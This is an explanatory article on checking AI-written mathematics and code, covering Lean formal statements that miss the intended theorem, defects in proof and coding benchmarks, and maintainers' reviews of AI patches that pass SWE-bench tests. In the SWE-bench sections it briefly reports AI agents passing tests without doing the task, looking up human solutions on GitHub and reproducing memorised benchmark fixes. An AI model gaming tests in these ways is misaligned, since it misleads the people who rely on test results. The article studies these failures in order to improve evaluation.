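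The three withdrawals are only weak evidence that formalisation reduces errors. None of the withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code, but all three withdrawals go back to one error. About 55% of all the manuscripts had no Lean code, so an error placed at random would more likely than not have been in one of those.

The two groups also differ in other ways, since OpenAI did not choose at random which results to formalise. Mathlib has far more of the definitions needed in some fields than in others. Algebraic geometry, for instance, may be both harder to formalise and harder to get right. A third explanation is that formalisation filtered out faulty proofs, since an attempt to formalise one should get stuck and leave the manuscript in the unformalised group. To tell these explanations apart, somebody would have to pick results at random, try to formalise them all and record how many attempts revealed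 an error.

The withdrawals show how errors spread through manuscripts that use each other's results. Hilbert's tenth problem is to find an algorithm that decides whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, and mathematicians have known since 1970 that none exists. One of OpenAI's manuscripts extends this answer to solutions in fractions. Its 62-page proof depends on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues were writing. A referee could spend weeks on the 62 pages, find nothing wrong and still not know whether the theorem is true. It would make sense to start by checking the manuscripts that many others depend on, regardless of their own importance.

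Mathematicians can also ask another AI system to look for errors in prose. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, a reviewing system that runs on language models. It found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, which may not be from the October release. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions still held after the preprints were revised.

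A second case in the *Notes* gives less reason to trust AI reviewers in general. A mathematician, Q. Tang, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Pro to draft a proof of a conjecture in representation theory, and OSVerify found a major error in it. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, found no errors. OSVerify then found another error that invalidated the repaired proof. Another AI reviewer can therefore still find errors after one reports none, whereas running Lean's kernel a second time on the same proof would add nothing.

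### What counts as formalised

The published figures for how much of the release OpenAI formalised look similar but measure different things. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of problems have a complete Lean certificate, which would be about 156 of the 372. Buzzard reports that about 45% of manuscripts, or about 325 of the 722, came with some Lean code, and also mentions 290 theorems with Lean code in the same post. The guide on Fortnow's website gives a badge to each "family" (OpenAI's grouping of manuscripts on one problem) that has a formalisation in the repository.

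Timing probably explains some of the differences, since OpenAI promised to add more formalisations and Buzzard wrote a month after the others. The unit counted matters more, because a family has nearly two manuscripts on average, and a problem can have one formalised manuscript and one unformalised. The word "complete" also matters, because code that proves a few intermediate steps counts towards Buzzard's 45% but not towards the 42%.

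*What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of the methods in the release, describes more precisely what the code covers. It lists the Lean coverage for the ionisation conjecture, which limits how many extra electrons an atom can hold, as "companions only", meaning that OpenAI formalised accompanying results but not the main one. It lists the coverage for a result on universal computation in fluid flows as "lemmas". A mathematician who saw only a yes-or-no badge for either family of results could easily conclude that Lean had checked the main theorem.

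### Lean code for a different theorem

Buzzard found that for around 38 of the 290 theorems, or 13%, the Lean code does not state the manuscript's main theorem, let alone prove it. OpenAI never claimed that it did. Buzzard's impression is that the company published when some formalisations were still incomplete and included what it had.

OpenAI's manuscript 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, for every dimension and every kind of number system. The multiplicity of a point on a geometric shape is a whole number that measures how far the shape is from being smooth there. It is 1 at a smooth point and 2 where two smooth curves cross. Algebraists describe such a point by a ring, a system of objects that they can add and multiply. Lech conjectured that the multiplicity cannot go down when they pass from one ring to a larger one in a well-behaved way,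 known as a flat extension. The main theorem in the manuscript's Lean code is Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement in its own right but which is not Lech's conjecture.

The statement-comparison tool from the Riemann case would not catch this mismatch. The code for manuscript 194 is in a folder of challenge files written for that tool, but the challenge file itself states Corollary 5.4. Someone still has to compare the manuscript's main theorem with the challenge file.

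This is an out-of-scope error in the terms used earlier, though a strange one, because nothing in the code is wrong. A person who can read Lean may need only minutes to see that a corollary is not the main theorem. This check takes little time compared with refereeing the proof, and it would be worth doing for every result. As of 12 November nobody had done it systematically, although Buzzard saw no reason to expect the remaining results to fail.

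The release also contains a result whose formal statement is easy to trust. The 199-page manuscript proves a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own `riemannZeta`, which leaves little room for a misleading definition. The proof of the full hypothesis that followed in November independently confirmed the result, since it showed that all nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2.

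### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

A formal statement can look like the right theorem and still be wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3. Buzzard's post includes a two-line Lean version that most readers would accept at a glance. Here it is in slightly different notation, with a disproof added:

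```
def FermatWithZero : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n

theorem refuted : ¬ FermatWithZero :=
  fun h => h 0 0 0 3 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
```

The symbol `ℕ` stands for the natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. Taking *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 and *n* = 3 gives 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. The disproof starts from an assumed proof `h` of the statement and applies it to these four numbers. The tactic `norm_num`, which does arithmetic, then confirms that 3 ≥ 3 and that the two sides are equal, which contradicts `h`.

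Requiring *a* and *b* to be greater than zero fixes the statement. A condition on *c* would be harmless but unnecessary, because *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* is already positive, so *c* cannot be zero.

The false version compiles, but no proof of it could, so nobody could use it to pass off a false theorem as Fermat's. But it is a bad exercise for an AI system, which will either fail because no proof exists or "solve" it by giving four small numbers as a counterexample, learning nothing about Fermat's Last Theorem.

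### Statements that are too strong or too weak

Let *T* be the theorem that the mathematician has in mind and *F* the formal statement that Lean checks. Whether a mismatch between them does harm depends on whether *F* implies *T*. If it does, a proof of *F* also proves *T*. A formaliser who forgets a condition usually produces a stronger *F* that implies *T*. If this *F* is true, the author has proved more than intended. If it is false, like the Fermat example, no proof exists.

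A mismatch is harmful when the formal statement *F* is weaker than the original theorem *T*, so that *T* implies *F* but *F* does not imply *T*. This can happen when the formaliser adds a condition, weakens the conclusion or defines a term too generously. Lean will accept a correct proof of *F*, but that proof does not establish *T*. A specialist reviewing a finished proof can therefore spend most of the available time checking whether *F* is weaker than *T*.

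The company Axiom announced that its AI system had produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The same reasoning explains why Buzzard considers the existence of this proof by far the strongest evidence that Axiom has stated the theorem correctly. This seemingly circular argument is partly sound. The list includes 26 exceptional groups, called sporadic, most of which Mathlib does not yet define. If Axiom's system had mistakenly defined some other group in place of one of these, the real one would be missing from the list, so the claim that the list is complete would be false and could not be proved.

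A proof offers no such protection against a definition that is too broad. If one entry on the list covered groups that do not belong there, the claim of completeness would become easier to prove. In the extreme case, the entry would cover every group and the theorem would be trivial. Unless the formal theorem also rules out superfluous entries, people have to check the definitions for this mistake.

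Reading the definitions behind a Lean statement can take weeks. The file with the classification theorem imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code in over 900 files. A reader needs only about 5,600 of those lines, which contain the definitions that matter, but somebody has to pick them out first. At an assumed pace of one minute per line, reading them would take 93 hours. The 10,000 lines behind the Hodge conjecture would take at least 167 hours, or about four working weeks, although the code does not try to prove the conjecture. Some of those lines build basic tools that Mathlib lacks, such as the cycle class map, which turns the smaller shapes inside a shape into the features that the conjecture is about.

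Much of this work only has to be done once. If experts check a definition of the cycle class map and add it to Mathlib, every later theorem that uses it will be easier to grade, as happened with the zeta function. But if each project's AI-written library defines its own version of the same objects, somebody has to check each version separately.

### How often formal statements are wrong

Compiling is a poor test of whether a Lean statement is faithful to the original. In one test, an AI system translated 400 graduate-level entries into Lean. Of its translations, 358 (89.5%) compiled, but only 242 (60.5%) counted as faithful, so 116 of the statements that compiled, nearly a third, did not match the original. Using the compiler as a first filter would have spared a human grader 42 entries and raised the share of faithful statements among those left to grade from 60.5% to 67.6%. That is a small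 gain, but compiling takes so little effort that there is no reason to skip it.

Human-made collections have errors too. Researchers test AI systems' skill at formal proof on benchmarks, which are sets of formal statements to prove. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, audits five widely used benchmarks and their modified copies, about ten thousand problems in all. Its automated tools produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 were "mechanically certified", meaning software had confirmed the defect, for example by proving a statement false.

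The other 4,435 findings may not be errors. Many of the rules behind them flag a pattern that often causes trouble, and a person has to decide whether it does in a particular problem. One problem may also produce several findings, so 4,833 findings in ten thousand problems do not mean that half the problems are faulty. The 398 certified findings are better read as a minimum, because they exclude defects that software could only suspect or could not detect.

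Some of the defects come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and division by zero gives 0. A textbook exercise might be to prove that (*x*² − 1)/(*x* − 1) = *x* + 1, with the assumption that *x* is not 1 left unstated. A literal Lean translation is false, because at *x* = 1 the left side is 0 and the right side is 2.

Correcting the defects moved the AI systems' scores in both directions. A false statement lowers scores because no system can prove it. A statement with contradictory assumptions raises the score of any system that finds the contradiction, since anything can be proved from it. If a benchmark contains both kinds of defect, the average score could be about right even though the systems are ranked in the wrong order.

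*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) re-examined miniF2F, a popular benchmark of 488 problems, mostly from school competitions, each written in both English and Lean. The two versions disagreed for more than half of the problems. The researchers gave AI systems only the English version. The systems had to write a Lean statement and prove it, and they scored only if the statement matched the question. The best combination of systems scored at most about 40% on the original benchmark and 70% on the corrected one. Those systems are now well out of date, but the size of the change shows how much errors in a benchmark can lower scores.

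A good school pupil can understand these problems, and many researchers had used the benchmark for years. Mismatches are probably at least as common in statements about Weil classes, which hardly anyone has read.

### Which defects software can find

Software can settle a question about a statement when the answer is itself a theorem. For example, a program can search for a proof that a statement is false or that its assumptions contradict each other, and Lean can check any proof it finds. A defect confirmed this way is never a false alarm, but failing to find a proof does not show that the statement is free of these defects. Lean cannot check whether a statement says what somebody meant, because the intended meaning exists only in English or in a mathematician's head.

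| Defect | Example | What software can do | What is left for a reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | Fermat's Last Theorem with zero allowed | Try small numbers, then prove the negation | Supply the missing condition |
| Contradictory assumptions | A claim about real numbers whose squares are negative | Prove that no such number exists | Work out the intended assumption |
| Quirk of Lean's arithmetic | A subtraction of natural numbers | Flag every place where it occurs | Decide whether it changes the meaning |
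| Simplified problem | "Find all solutions" becomes "show that 2 is a solution" | Very little | Compare the formal and informal versions |
| Wrong definition | A definition that covers too many groups | Run tests that a person has chosen | Choose the tests and read the definition |

Software has trouble detecting when a formal statement simplifies the original problem, because the simplified statement is still true and provable, and its assumptions are sensible. For a competition problem, any careful person who reads Lean can spot the simplification with enough effort. For Lech's conjecture, the reader also has to know which conditions mathematicians regard as harmless and which would remove the difficulty.

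Language models can help with the comparison, and the ICML audit includes prompts for finding mismatches in meaning. The prompts are designed to find as many defects as possible, which usually means more false alarms. The model's output is an opinion, so a person can use it to decide where to look first, but not as a reason to skip the rest.

Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI systems have translated into Lean, also divides the checking between software and people. The kernel has checked the formalisations, and none contains the placeholder `sorry`, but the collection carries a notice that people still need to verify whether the statements are faithful, including the wording of "megatheorems", major results that the papers cite. An error there could be as serious as one in the main theorem, since a proof that relies on a misquoted result may be valid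 in Lean but worthless to a mathematician.

### The committee on the Yang–Mills proof

The most thorough published review of an AI-written formal statement concerns a later OpenAI result, the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory. Physicists use Yang–Mills theories to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei, but nobody had shown that such a quantum theory makes mathematical sense in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). Proving this is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems. The other half, proving that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, remained open.

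OpenAI took its proof to five experts, who formed a committee under David Gross, who won a Nobel Prize for work on the strong nuclear force. Another member, Arthur Jaffe, had co-written the official description of the prize problem. The committee had not expected or asked for the submission, and decided to check it before passing it on. This is about as good a panel of specialist readers as any proof could get, and few of the other 372 problems will attract one like it.

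A computer could confirm that the Lean proof was valid, so the committee reviewed what a computer could not judge. On 3 November it said it was comparing the definitions with those that physicists and mathematicians normally use, the formal statement of the problem with the standard one, and the Lean code with the accompanying prose proof. The committee had hoped to release the Lean proof the following week, but the review took longer, and the last of OpenAI's material was not published until 25 November.

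Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the committee found the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory in question was Yang–Mills theory. To take an extreme example, a theorem stating only that *some* theory satisfies the usual mathematical axioms for a quantum field theory would be true but of no interest, because long-known quantum theories of particles that never interact already satisfy them. OpenAI's theorem needed to tie the theory more closely to Yang–Mills in particular.

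The committee wrote stronger tests of its own, and the submission passed them. The construction was already good enough, and only the theorem stated about it was too weak. This was an almost purely knowledge-limited error. No kernel could have caught it, because the weaker theorem was true and the proof was valid. A careful reader of Lean would also have missed it without knowing what distinguishes Yang–Mills theory from related theories. Once the experts had put that knowledge into formal tests, a computer could do the checking again.

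The committee also concluded that OpenAI had not properly acknowledged the earlier work on which the construction rests. Lean can show which axioms and library theorems a proof depends on, but not whose idea the construction was. Software that looks up references would not have helped much either, because it checks only the works that a paper cites, and recognising a borrowed construction takes someone who knows the original.

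Other scientists criticised the committee for holding the proof back during the review. Douglas and colleagues reply that the two shortcomings are a good argument for a short, fixed delay, so that a proof can appear with an account of what it does and does not establish. They also concede that the group applying such a rule should not set it, and that physicists have not yet discussed the matter openly. Until they do, the committee will release material as it arrives. On 25 November it published everything else OpenAI had submitted, marking each item as unassessed and noting the problems already known.

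## AI code that passes the tests, reviewed by project maintainers

A Lean proof covers every case of its formal statement. Most software has no formal statement, so programmers rely on unit tests, and code that passes can still fail on inputs the tests don't cover.

### How unit tests work

This short Python function should return the median of a list. Three unit tests follow it:

```python
def median(numbers):
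    return sorted(numbers)[len(numbers) // 2]

assert median([5]) == 5
assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
assert median([9, 1, 7, 3, 5]) == 5
```

The function sorts the list and picks the middle item. Each `assert` line runs it once and stops with an error if the result is not the expected one. All three tests pass, but they only use lists of odd length. `median([1, 2, 3, 4])` returns 3 instead of the standard 2.5, because the function takes the upper of the two middle items instead of averaging them.

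Programmers often judge a set of tests by its coverage, the share of the code that runs during testing. Coverage here is 100%, because the function's only instruction runs in every test. A fourth test on a list of four numbers would expose the fault, but somebody has to think of it and decide what answer to expect. The `median_high` function in Python's statistics library is designed to return 3 for this list, so whether 3 is an error depends on what the user wanted.

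Tests have an advantage over comparing the code with a reference solution, since correct solutions can look very different from each other. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 33 studies, cites a sample of 177 correct fixes, 45 of which differed from the developers' own.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is the best-known test of AI systems on real software problems. It has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task began with an *issue*, a post reporting a problem. A developer then wrote a *patch*, a proposed change to the source code, along with tests for it. A *maintainer*, one of the people who decide which patches a project accepts, merged the patch into the code. The AI system is given the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and must write its own patch.

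The patch then has to pass two sets of the project's tests, which the AI system doesn't see, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The first set fails on the old code and passes once the issue is fixed. The second set passes both before and after the fix, so it catches patches that break something else.

OpenAI created this version in 2024 after finding that an earlier collection contained vague descriptions and unfair tests. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three assigned to each, and kept 500. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark on new models, says on its page *SWE-bench Verified* that it blocks network access and deletes the project's later history so that a model cannot look up the human solution.

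### What the maintainers accepted

A score on SWE-bench Verified is the share of tasks on which a system's patch passes the tests. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported how many passing patches maintainers would accept. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and 265 of these patches had passed the tests. Two of the reviewers maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one maintains the documentation generator Sphinx, and one maintains the unit-testing tool pytest. The patches came from four versions of Anthropic's Claude, from 3.5 Sonnet to 4.5 Sonnet, and from OpenAI's GPT-5.

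The maintainers worked on GitHub, where they normally review code, and METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI system had written a patch. METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 32 of these, or 68%. Code reviewers often disagree. Wu and colleagues describe an older study in which five developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118.

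METR corrected for this by dividing every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. The correction assumes that the maintainers accept 68% of good patches and no bad ones. If they also accepted some bad patches, the adjusted scores are too high. Some reviewers may also have recognised the human patches from their project's history, which could have raised the 68% and made the correction too small.

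Acceptance was on average 34.9 percentage points below the test score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards. The two gaps also reveal the averages behind them. If *T* is the share of patches that pass the tests and *M* the share that maintainers accept, then

$$T - M = 34.9 \quad\text{and}\quad T - \frac{M}{0.681} = 24.2,$$

which gives a *T* of about 58% and an *M* of about 23%, or 34% after the adjustment. The maintainers would therefore turn down about 60% of the passing patches, or 42% after the adjustment. METR sums this up as roughly half.

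The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so their larger gaps could come from either a strict reviewer or weak tests. METR also found that test scores rose faster than acceptance, by 9.6 points a year, but considers this weak evidence. Without GPT-5, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

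### Why they rejected patches

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not solve the problem or had bugs, which METR calls a failure of core functionality. Others solved it but broke code elsewhere. Most of the rest had poor code quality, such as long-winded code or code that did not follow the project's style standards. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to core functionality failures.

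When a patch is rejected because its core functionality fails, the tests have missed a fault they should have caught, since the first set is meant to check whether the patch fixes the issue. The same is true when a patch is rejected for breaking other code, which the second set is meant to catch. The tests are not meant to catch poor code quality, or a security hole that nobody wrote a test for. Some quality problems can be caught by a linter, a program that flags breaches of style rules, and many projects run one automatically before a maintainer looks at a patch. METR could not keep such tools running on old versions of the code, so its reviewers may have rejected some patches for faults that a linter would have caught first.

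The mix of faults changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed on core functionality. With Claude 4 Opus, many patches that would once have failed the tests now passed and had only quality problems, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved the quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Claude models. The tests' miss rate measured on one model could therefore be badly wrong for the next.

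METR does not claim the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. They had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, is now more than a year old. The maintainers could not run the tests themselves but knew the patches had passed some, which may have affected how closely they looked. METR also told the maintainers to ignore whether a patch came with proper tests of its own, which these projects normally require, and this favoured the AI systems.

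### The tests as a first filter

A project that gets more AI patches than it can review could run the tests first and read only the patches that pass. METR's averages imply roughly this result for 100 patches, after the adjustment for noise:

| | Fail the tests | Pass the tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers would merge | 2 | 34 | 36 |
| Maintainers would not merge | 40 | 24 | 64 |
| Total | 42 | 58 | 100 |

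The filter removes 42 patches before the maintainers review them and raises the share worth merging from 36% to 58%. It detects about 62% of the unacceptable patches. Its detection rate for functional errors alone must be higher, because some of the 24 unacceptable patches it misses have only quality problems.

The 2 in the top row is the least certain number. It comes from a check in which maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. That is 3.7% of the issues, but a sample this small is compatible with any rate up to about 19%, and METR did not choose the patches at random. The 3.7% is a share of the rejected work, whereas the false-alarm rate is the share of good patches that the tests reject. If the 2 is accurate, that rate is 2 in 36, or about 6%.

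METR asked the maintainers to record how long each review took, but the study does not report those times. The number of patches that people can skip is therefore known, but not how many hours that saves.

The nearest substitute is the time needed to repair a patch, which METR (2025) estimated in an earlier, smaller comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis, and passed the human developers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR's staff, not the maintainers, reviewed 15 of the patches and judged none fit to merge. They estimated that the four that had passed the tests needed another 26 minutes of work on average, about a third of the 1.3 hours per task that the original developers had needed. The average for all 15 was 42 minutes, which implies about 48 minutes for the 11 that had failed.

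Whether a patch passed the tests said little about its other faults:

| Fault | Of 11 patches that failed the tests | Of 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Four passing patches are far too few for precise percentages, but the pattern is what we would expect if the errors that tests check for were nearly independent of the errors they don't. The tasks were also much larger than those in the 2026 study, which helps explain why none of the AI patches was ready. The human patches changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the 2026 sample.

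AI models sometimes pass tests without doing the task. METR checked for this manually and excluded several runs in which the agent had found the human solution on GitHub.

### Tests that reject correct patches

OpenAI found many more false alarms in harder tasks than METR did in its sample, where one issue in 27 suggests that they are rare. OpenAI picked the 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49, the tests required details of one particular solution. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned.

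One task involves pylint, a program that analyses Python code and has a component that draws diagrams. An issue asked for the diagrams to include type hints, the notes in which programmers record what kind of data a variable holds. The developer who fixed this created a function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that function by name, but the issue does not mention the name. A patch that draws the diagrams correctly but uses a different function name fails with an import error before any test runs.

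In another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, the original patch fixed three issues with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The description given to the models covered only one of them, a missing root at zero, but the tests checked all three. Models often fixed that issue but failed the tests for the other two.

Wu and colleagues point out that the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a model kept failing. But even if none of the other 362 problems has a flaw, the 82 flawed ones are 16% of the benchmark's 500. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

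OpenAI's result and METR's can both be right, because false alarms make up a larger share of rejections as models improve. Suppose that 10 of 100 tasks have faulty tests that reject every solution, even correct ones. A system that can solve half of all the tasks gets 55 rejections, 45 for real errors on the other 90 tasks and 10 from the faulty tests. Five of those 10 rejected solutions are correct, so about 9% of the system's rejections are false alarms. A system that can solve 95% of the tasks gets 14 or 15 rejections, and about two thirds of them are false alarms. The models in METR's study were closer to the first system. If a maintainer discarded every failing patch from a much stronger model without looking at it, most of the discarded patches might be correct.

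A model can still pass an unfair test if it has memorized the original solution from its training data. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the web framework Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. Every leading model OpenAI examined could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-Bench Pro.

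OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks are broken. Overly strict tests were again a common problem, but reviewers also found tests that let incomplete fixes pass. Human engineers named such weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while a review led by AI agents found them in only 4.1%.

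Both benchmarks took their tests from patches that developers had already written. Developers write such tests to check that their own patch works, so they have no reason to allow for other people's solutions. Tests written for grading seem to do much better. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, reports that an independent judge disputed 1.4% of the verdicts on DeepSWE, a benchmark with new tasks and hand-written checks, compared with 32.4% on SWE-Bench Pro.

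### Stronger tests

Researchers have also tried to repair the existing tests. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, start from a Django task about passing a database password to another program. The password has to travel through an environment variable, a setting that one program hands to another and that can only contain text:

```python
env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)   # the developers' patch
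env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd        # 25 AI patches
```

The developers' version converts the password to text first. The original test only tries the password `'secret'`, which is already text, so both versions pass. A user whose password is stored as a number would get an error from the version that skips this step. Anyone could find this fault by trying a number, but someone who knows how environment variables work is more likely to think of trying one.

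Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 to write additional tests in two stages. In the first, it wrote tests for the issue, then added tests for nearby lines of code that the initial tests did not run. In the second, it wrote deliberately faulty versions of the developers' patch, kept those that still passed, and wrote tests to catch them. Although a language model wrote them, the finished tests are ordinary programs with fixed expectations. The second stage helped much more than the extra coverage did. The initial tests exposed at least one faulty patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Covering more lines raised this to 198, and the second stage raised it to 251.

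The researchers ran the new tests on 11,041 patches from 30 leading AI agents, all of which had passed the original tests. Of these, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the new tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. Two of the researchers examined 100 of the failed patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes that handled the main case but not the unusual ones.

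Stronger tests can also become too strict. When the researchers inspected their tests by hand, they found that new tests for 53 tasks depended on details of the developers' patch, and corrected them. Leaving out those 53 tasks still gives 1,683 rejections, or 15%, so the main result does not depend on the corrections. METR's maintainers turned down 42% of passing patches after adjustment, about twice the share that the stronger tests rejected. The two studies used different models and projects, but the comparison suggests that better tests could catch a substantial part of what maintainers reject, while leaving much of the judgment about quality to people.

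People cannot always tell whether a patch that fails a new test is wrong. Wu and colleagues describe PatchDiff, which runs an AI patch and the developers' patch on the same generated inputs and flags any difference in behaviour. It flagged 260 of 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Reviewers examined 77 of these and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51 because the issue did not specify what the program should do in those cases. Similarly, a reviewer of the `median` function could not call 3 right or wrong without knowing which kind of median the user wanted.

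The software that reads the test results can also be wrong. In another study in the audit, fixing errors in the program that extracts verdicts from the test logs changed the outcome for 79 patches in SWE-bench Verified, with no change to the patches or the tests.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a more cautious way to strengthen tests. Two families of language models look for wrong patches that pass the tests, and must confirm each one with an input on which it fails. That input becomes a new test only if the developers' patch and every patch not labelled wrong pass it. This produced 493 tests for 143 tasks. Two people checked 15 of the patches labelled wrong. One agreed with the label in 10 cases and the other in 12, so a confirmed counterexample still left some room for dispute.

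### Tests written by the AI system

A new issue in a working project usually has no test yet, so AI agents often write their own, which can contain the same misunderstanding as the patch. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which a system generated tests for 449 tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches had to pass them. Of the 229 first attempts that passed the generated tests, 50 (21.8%) failed the benchmark's hidden tests. After the system revised its patches in response to the test results, 251 passed the generated tests, but 64 of these (25.5%) failed the hidden tests. METR's models had no chance to revise their patches, and that chance might therefore help less if the only feedback came from generated tests.

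Generated tests can also reject too many correct patches to be an efficient first filter. In another experiment in the audit, they raised the share of correct patches among those accepted to 47.8%, but rejected four fifths of the correct patches. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) applies a stricter standard, requiring a set of tests to accept every correct patch in a sample and reject every incorrect one. The best system met this standard on 9.21% of the tasks, although its tests correctly failed on the old code and passed on the developers' fix on 59.29%.

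Some AI-written tests do not distinguish the old code from the new. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined patches that AI agents wrote to make programs faster and that maintainers merged. In 17 of 28 cases, the accompanying tests also passed on the slow code, so passing them did not show that the patch had improved the speed.

### Criteria written by maintainers

The closest follow-up to METR's study with newer models is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source developers turned their own standards for merging a patch into written criteria for 150 tasks. A patch that fails any essential criterion scores zero, and meeting the other criteria adds to its score.

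Fixed programs check many of these criteria. They run unit tests and linters, and reject patches that change too many lines or files that should not be touched. They also run the agent's own tests on the original code, where those tests must fail. This check would have caught the 17 useless tests above. A language model adapts the tests to the names in the patch before they run, so that a solution isn't rejected because of a function's name. Language models also judge readability and style.

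One task shows how unit tests can miss problems in code. The agent has to create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning in a C++ program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so no test of the program's present output could catch the problem. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of each of these warnings will go there. The maintainer had made proper use of the function an essential criterion, so the patch scored zero.

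Claude Opus 4.8, the best model when the benchmark was released in June 2026, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Stronger models have appeared since. The scores also can't be used to update the gap METR reported, because Cognition did not have maintainers review the same patches independently of the criteria.

The criteria took more than 40 hours per task, or over 6,000 hours in total. If a maintainer needed half an hour to review a patch, the same time would cover 12,000 reviews. Cognition runs each model five times on every task at each level of reasoning effort, which makes 750 patches per model at each level. At that rate, reviewing 16 such sets of patches would take about as long as the criteria did. A benchmark that many companies use could reach that number, but a project that wants to fix an issue once would do better to have a maintainer read the patch.

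Maintainers miss errors too. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 patches by AI agents after maintainers had merged them, and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human patches in the same projects. When merged, the patches that later needed a fix looked almost the same as the others.

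## Code that works but is insecure

A program can do everything its users ask for and still be unsafe to run. The Python function below lets a small shop's customers download their invoices. Two unit tests follow it:

```python
invoices = {1: ("ana", "Ana owes 40 euros"),
            2: ("ben", "Ben owes 75 euros")}

def download(user, number):
    owner, text = invoices[number]
    return text

assert download("ana", 1) == "Ana owes 40 euros"
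assert download("ben", 2) == "Ben owes 75 euros"
```

Both tests pass because each customer gets the right invoice. But the function never compares `user` with `owner`, so it gives Ana's invoice to anyone who asks for number 1. A line that raises an error when the two names differ would fix this, and both tests would still pass.

Programmers usually write tests from a description of what a feature should do. The things it must never do make a much longer list, and hardly anyone includes them in a request. A security test for this function covers one of them:

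```python
def leaks(user, number):
    try:
        return invoices[number][1] in str(download(user, number))
    except Exception:
        return False

assert not leaks("ben", 1)
```

This test fails if Ben receives the text of Ana's invoice. It accepts any kind of refusal, so the programmer can return either an error or an empty reply. It would also accept a function that does nothing.

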